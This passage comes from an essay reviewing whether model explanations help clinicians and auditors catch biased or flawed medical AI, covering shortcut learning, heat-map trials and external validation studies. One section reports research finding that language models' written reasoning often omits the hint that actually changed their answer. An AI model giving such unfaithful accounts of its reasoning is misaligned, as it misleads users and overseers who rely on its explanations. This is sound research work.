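| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heat maps | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations were less favorable toward the flawed model than people who saw only predictions. But their median rating was 3, which meant they were undecided, and an undecided hospital might still buy the product. People who saw influential training images also gave the normal model a median rating of 3, so they hadn't told the two models apart.

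Only people who saw concept scores and had been warned rejected the flawed model. A concept score measures how much an answer depends on something a person chose in advance, such as a tag. The person collects example images that contain the tag, and a program calculates whether moving the network's internal numbers closer to those the examples produce raises the score for the answer. This works well when the person already suspects a particular feature. But with the hand X-rays, someone who tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and finger joints, would have found nothing unusual about the flawed network.

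### A signal spread through the whole X-ray

Warning people about a cue is of little use if they can't see it. Radiologists generally believe that identifying a patient's race from a medical image is almost impossible. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race. The networks had AUCs of about 0.97 to 0.99 on chest X-rays from three collections, and at least 0.91 when tested on a collection they had not trained on.

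The researchers tried to find out how the models predicted race from the images. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses with at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached only 0.65. Bone density was another possible explanation, but removing the brightest parts of the image, where bone appears, left the AUC for Black patients at about 0.95.

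The team then degraded the images with a filter that kept only fine texture. The radiologists on the team could not recognise the results as X-rays, but the networks still identified race well. In most cases the networks did nearly as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. Heat maps didn't consistently highlight any one region. When the team covered the highlighted regions, the AUC fell but stayed at 0.67 or above. Those regions did matter, but other regions carried the same information.

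These networks were trained to recognise race, so they don't show that a network trained to diagnose disease uses race. Gichoya and colleagues say they did not establish any new difference in accuracy between racial groups. Achara and colleagues cite research in which medical models had learned to represent age or sex, but this did not always make their predictions unfair.

A network's ability to predict race may also depend on the type of image. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* used ultrasound videos of the heart. Its networks predicted age and sex accurately, but they predicted race less well, and even less well at other institutions. The study suggests that they were predicting race from characteristics that differ between racial groups in the data. Whether a diagnostic network detects race directly or infers it from such characteristics, its reliance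 on race would be hard to see in a heat map, which could highlight ordinary anatomy.

### The missing red square

The cue may also be absent from the image the person is examining. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows, and put a red square in the bottom right corner of training images that showed sheep. The network learned to rely on the square, so it often called sheep cows in the test images, which had no square. For one such mistake, Grad-CAM, which can only highlight parts of the image being examined, mainly highlighted the sheep.

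Their alternative looks for the parts of the training images that taught the network its mistake. It begins by scoring how closely each training image is related to the test image:

S = (g_test · g_train) / (‖g_test‖ ‖g_train‖)

Here g_test lists how the network's error on the test image would respond to a small change in each of its adjustable numbers, and g_train does the same for a training image. In a network with only two adjustable numbers, if the lists are (3, 4) and (4, 3), S is 24/25, or 0.96, so an adjustment that reduces one error also reduces the other. If the lists are (3, 4) and (−4, 3), S is 0, and learning from the training image has almost no effect on the test image's error. A heat map of the training image shows which pixels affect S most.

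For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with red squares, and the heat map highlighted the square. Bacha and George show this for a single test image. In another experiment, as they put squares in more of the training images, the network got worse at recognising sheep and their method gave the square more importance, as a working method should.

The chest-drain network described earlier has the same problem. When it misses a collapsed lung in a patient without a drain, the heat map has no drain to highlight. Tracing the mistake back to the training images might reveal the drain's role, but a hospital that buys a finished product usually doesn't have those images.

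### Clinicians with a biased assistant

Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, told The Hospitalist that regulatory guidance had suggested explanations could limit the harm from biased AI, although nobody had established that they did. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states.

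Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was the cause. They assessed two patients without AI, three with advice from a standard model, and three with advice from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. For a ninth patient, the advice came from a colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the AI's predictions and 226 to see heat maps as well.

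One bias made the model rate pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Others linked heart failure to a high body-mass index and COPD to a blurred X-ray. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps revealed the biases by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 68.3 to 77.8). The table gives the change from that level in percentage points, with confidence intervals in brackets.

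| Model | Predictions only | Predictions and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heat maps recovered 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made the loss slightly worse or reversed more than half of it. Clinicians who had the heat maps still did much worse than clinicians with no AI, though the trial does not prove that heat maps are useless against bias.

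To catch the age bias from the heat maps, the clinicians had to see that the bright area was over bone, connect thin bone with old age, and suspect that the model was using age in place of signs of pneumonia. Each of them saw only three cases with biased advice, too few to make a pattern easy to notice. An auditor who reviewed several hundred of the same heat maps at once might have found it, but clinicians on a ward decide about one patient at a time.

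### Trials with better results

Explanations look more useful when the AI is right. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a benefit but acknowledges that it tested only correct advice. Suppose an explanation makes doctors accept 90 per cent of recommendations instead of 70, whether or not they are sound. In a study of 100 correct recommendations, the 20 extra acceptances make the study a success, but if the recommendations were all wrong, doctors would accept 20 more pieces of bad advice.

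*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, rated only eight of its studies (15.7 per cent) as having a low risk of bias. In one of them, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with a heat map too. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the prediction, and to 88.5 per cent with the heat map, a further increase that was not statistically significant. Since the conditions came in that order, practice may also explain part of the improvement.

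Another of the eight studies compared altered images with two kinds of heat map among 118 people. Those who saw altered images reported better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction. But the participants weren't medical experts, and greater trust helps only if the model is reliable.

*Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, that explanations people could verify encouraged them to check the evidence in the image. Participants decided whether chest X-rays showed fluid around the lungs, with AI recommendations that were right for 18 images and wrong for 6. Explanations suit this task because the X-ray is on the screen and the reader can look for the fluid. By contrast, a clinician in Jabbour's trial who checked the highlighted bone would have found that it really was thin. One weakness of the eye-tracking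 study is that everyone got wrong advice on the same six images, which may have been harder or easier than the rest.

Doctors can also reject bad advice without relying on the explanation. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024), 19 intensive-care physicians treated a mannequin in simulated sepsis cases. An AI recommended doses of fluid and of drugs that raise blood pressure, and some of its recommendations were unsafe. The physicians looked longer at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they didn't look longer at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. They apparently recognised strange doses from their own knowledge.

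Changing how an AI gives its advice may help more than explaining it. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022) reviews earlier evidence that explanations don't solve the problem of undetected mistakes and can make it worse. Its own experiment used a model biased towards calling the police when a person in a mental health crisis was Black or Muslim. Many participants followed the model when it recommended an action, but when it only flagged a risk of violence, they chose much as they did without it.

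### Reasons written by language models

A language model can explain its answers in ordinary sentences, which are easier to read than a heat map. To test whether the explanations are complete, researchers ask a question twice, the second time with a cue that shouldn't matter, such as a hint that the answer is C. If the answer changes to C, the cue changed it, and a complete explanation would include the cue. Suppose the hint changes 40 answers and 10 of the explanations include it. The other 30, or 75 per cent, omit the cue that changed the answer.

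In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, an early test of this kind, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) arranged the example questions so that the right answer was always A, and the models began to favour A. Of 426 explanations that supported the resulting wrong answers, one mentioned the pattern and the rest gave plausible arguments for A.

Later models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to multiple-choice questions, some from a collection of exams that includes medicine and law. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. These rates cover all subjects, so they may differ for medical or legal questions. Newer models have since replaced both models.

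In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) changed one fact about a patient at a time in medical questions to see which facts affected a model's answer, then compared these with the facts that the model's explanation cited as reasons. They found that some explanations were misleading about which evidence had mattered. A doctor reading one of these might check the wrong part of the record.

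The language models changed some of their answers about Strasbourg cases when researchers only reworded the question, which suggests a similar gap in law. A model can support either answer with a legal argument, but that argument is unlikely to mention the wording that changed the answer. A lawyer could detect this by asking the question in several ways, without relying on the model's explanation.

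### Three errors found without an explanation

Some of the best-known errors in medical models came to light through checks that didn't involve explaining the model. American hospitals and insurers used a commercial risk score to choose patients for extra care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the scores with how ill the patients were. At the score that automatically qualified patients for extra care, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

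The disparity arose because the model predicted the cost of care, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. As a forecast of cost, the score was accurate for both groups. A list of the model's weights would have shown sensible predictors of cost, and a reader could have approved them all. The researchers worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health, which reduced the disparity by 84 per cent in tests. *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of academic physicians that discusses the case, warns that bias also persists in models trained on doctors' actual decisions, so replacing cost with another record of past care may not be enough.

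Hundreds of American hospitals used a model sold by Epic to warn of sepsis. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan and found an AUC of 0.63. At the warning level they tested, it flagged 18 per cent of stays but missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis. The researchers needed only the model's scores and the patients' outcomes, not its secret formula. The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model.

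*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that recognised hip fractures in X-rays with an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers matched test patients with and without fractures on traits such as age, the AUC fell to 0.67. When they also matched hospital factors, such as the scanner and whether the doctor had marked the X-ray as urgent, it fell to 0.52, about the level of guessing.

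The network's success came almost entirely from patient and hospital factors. Adebayo and colleagues cite it as a network that relied on the type of scanner, but matching all the factors together doesn't show how much any one contributed. Matching only the scanner, or altering whatever reveals it in the image, would test the scanner's contribution. No hospital used the network, so there was no deployed system to correct.

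These checks and the comparison of OxRec's code with its published formula didn't need a separate explanation of the model, but each needed information that a doctor with one patient lacks. Finding the cost error required a measure of illness that the model hadn't used, the sepsis test required thousands of outcomes, and the fracture test required records of how the hospital had handled each patient.

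### Explanations for a single patient

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that doctors should not rely on explanations of individual predictions. They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors understand how a model behaves in general. But they say that doctors reading a single patient's heat map have to guess which feature of a highlighted area the model used, and tend to assume it was the one they would have used.

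Since the explanation may also be wrong, Ghassemi and colleagues trust thorough testing on many patients. They compare AI to drugs such as paracetamol, which doctors prescribe because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how.

The comparison with paracetamol is imperfect because the drug works much the same way in the next hospital, whereas a model's accuracy can depend on the local scanner or on how staff record a diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues found that even external tests can miss some shortcuts. This is a good reason to explain models during development, which Ghassemi and colleagues don't oppose, but it doesn't justify showing a heat map to the doctor treating a patient.

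Rudin recommends using a transparent model, which avoids the risk of a wrong explanation. But people may still interpret the model unreliably, as the team in Münster did when it tended to invent reasons for its transparent model's curves.

In *To explain or not to explain?*, Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) considered a system that checks emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. They concluded that the value of an explanation depends on, among other things, who receives it, the system's role in the decision and its performance in tests. A dispatcher with seconds to act can do little with an explanation, but a person reviewing last month's calls might learn a lot from one.

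*Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (2025) draws a distinction similar to that of Ghassemi and colleagues. It recommends using explanations of the whole model to find systematic bias. To trace the causes of mistakes, it suggests comparing the factors behind correct and incorrect predictions, but warns that these may overlap.

The case against explaining a prediction for an individual patient is weakest when the error is in that patient's record. Suppose the list of factors behind a woman's risk score includes a previous heart attack, which raised her risk by 5 points, but she has never had one. She or her doctor can spot the mistake at once. Glenn Rodríguez found an error of this kind on his COMPAS form but couldn't find out how much it had affected his score.

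The trials described here planted faults in the model or its advice but left the patients' records correct. They therefore didn't test whether explanations help clinicians catch wrong entries in the records, the errors explanations seem best suited to expose. The trials also used written cases, stored scans or simulated patients, so they could not show whether explanations prevent mistakes in actual care. A fairer trial would plant wrong entries in some records and compare clinicians who see how much each entry contributed to the score with clinicians who see only the score and the record.
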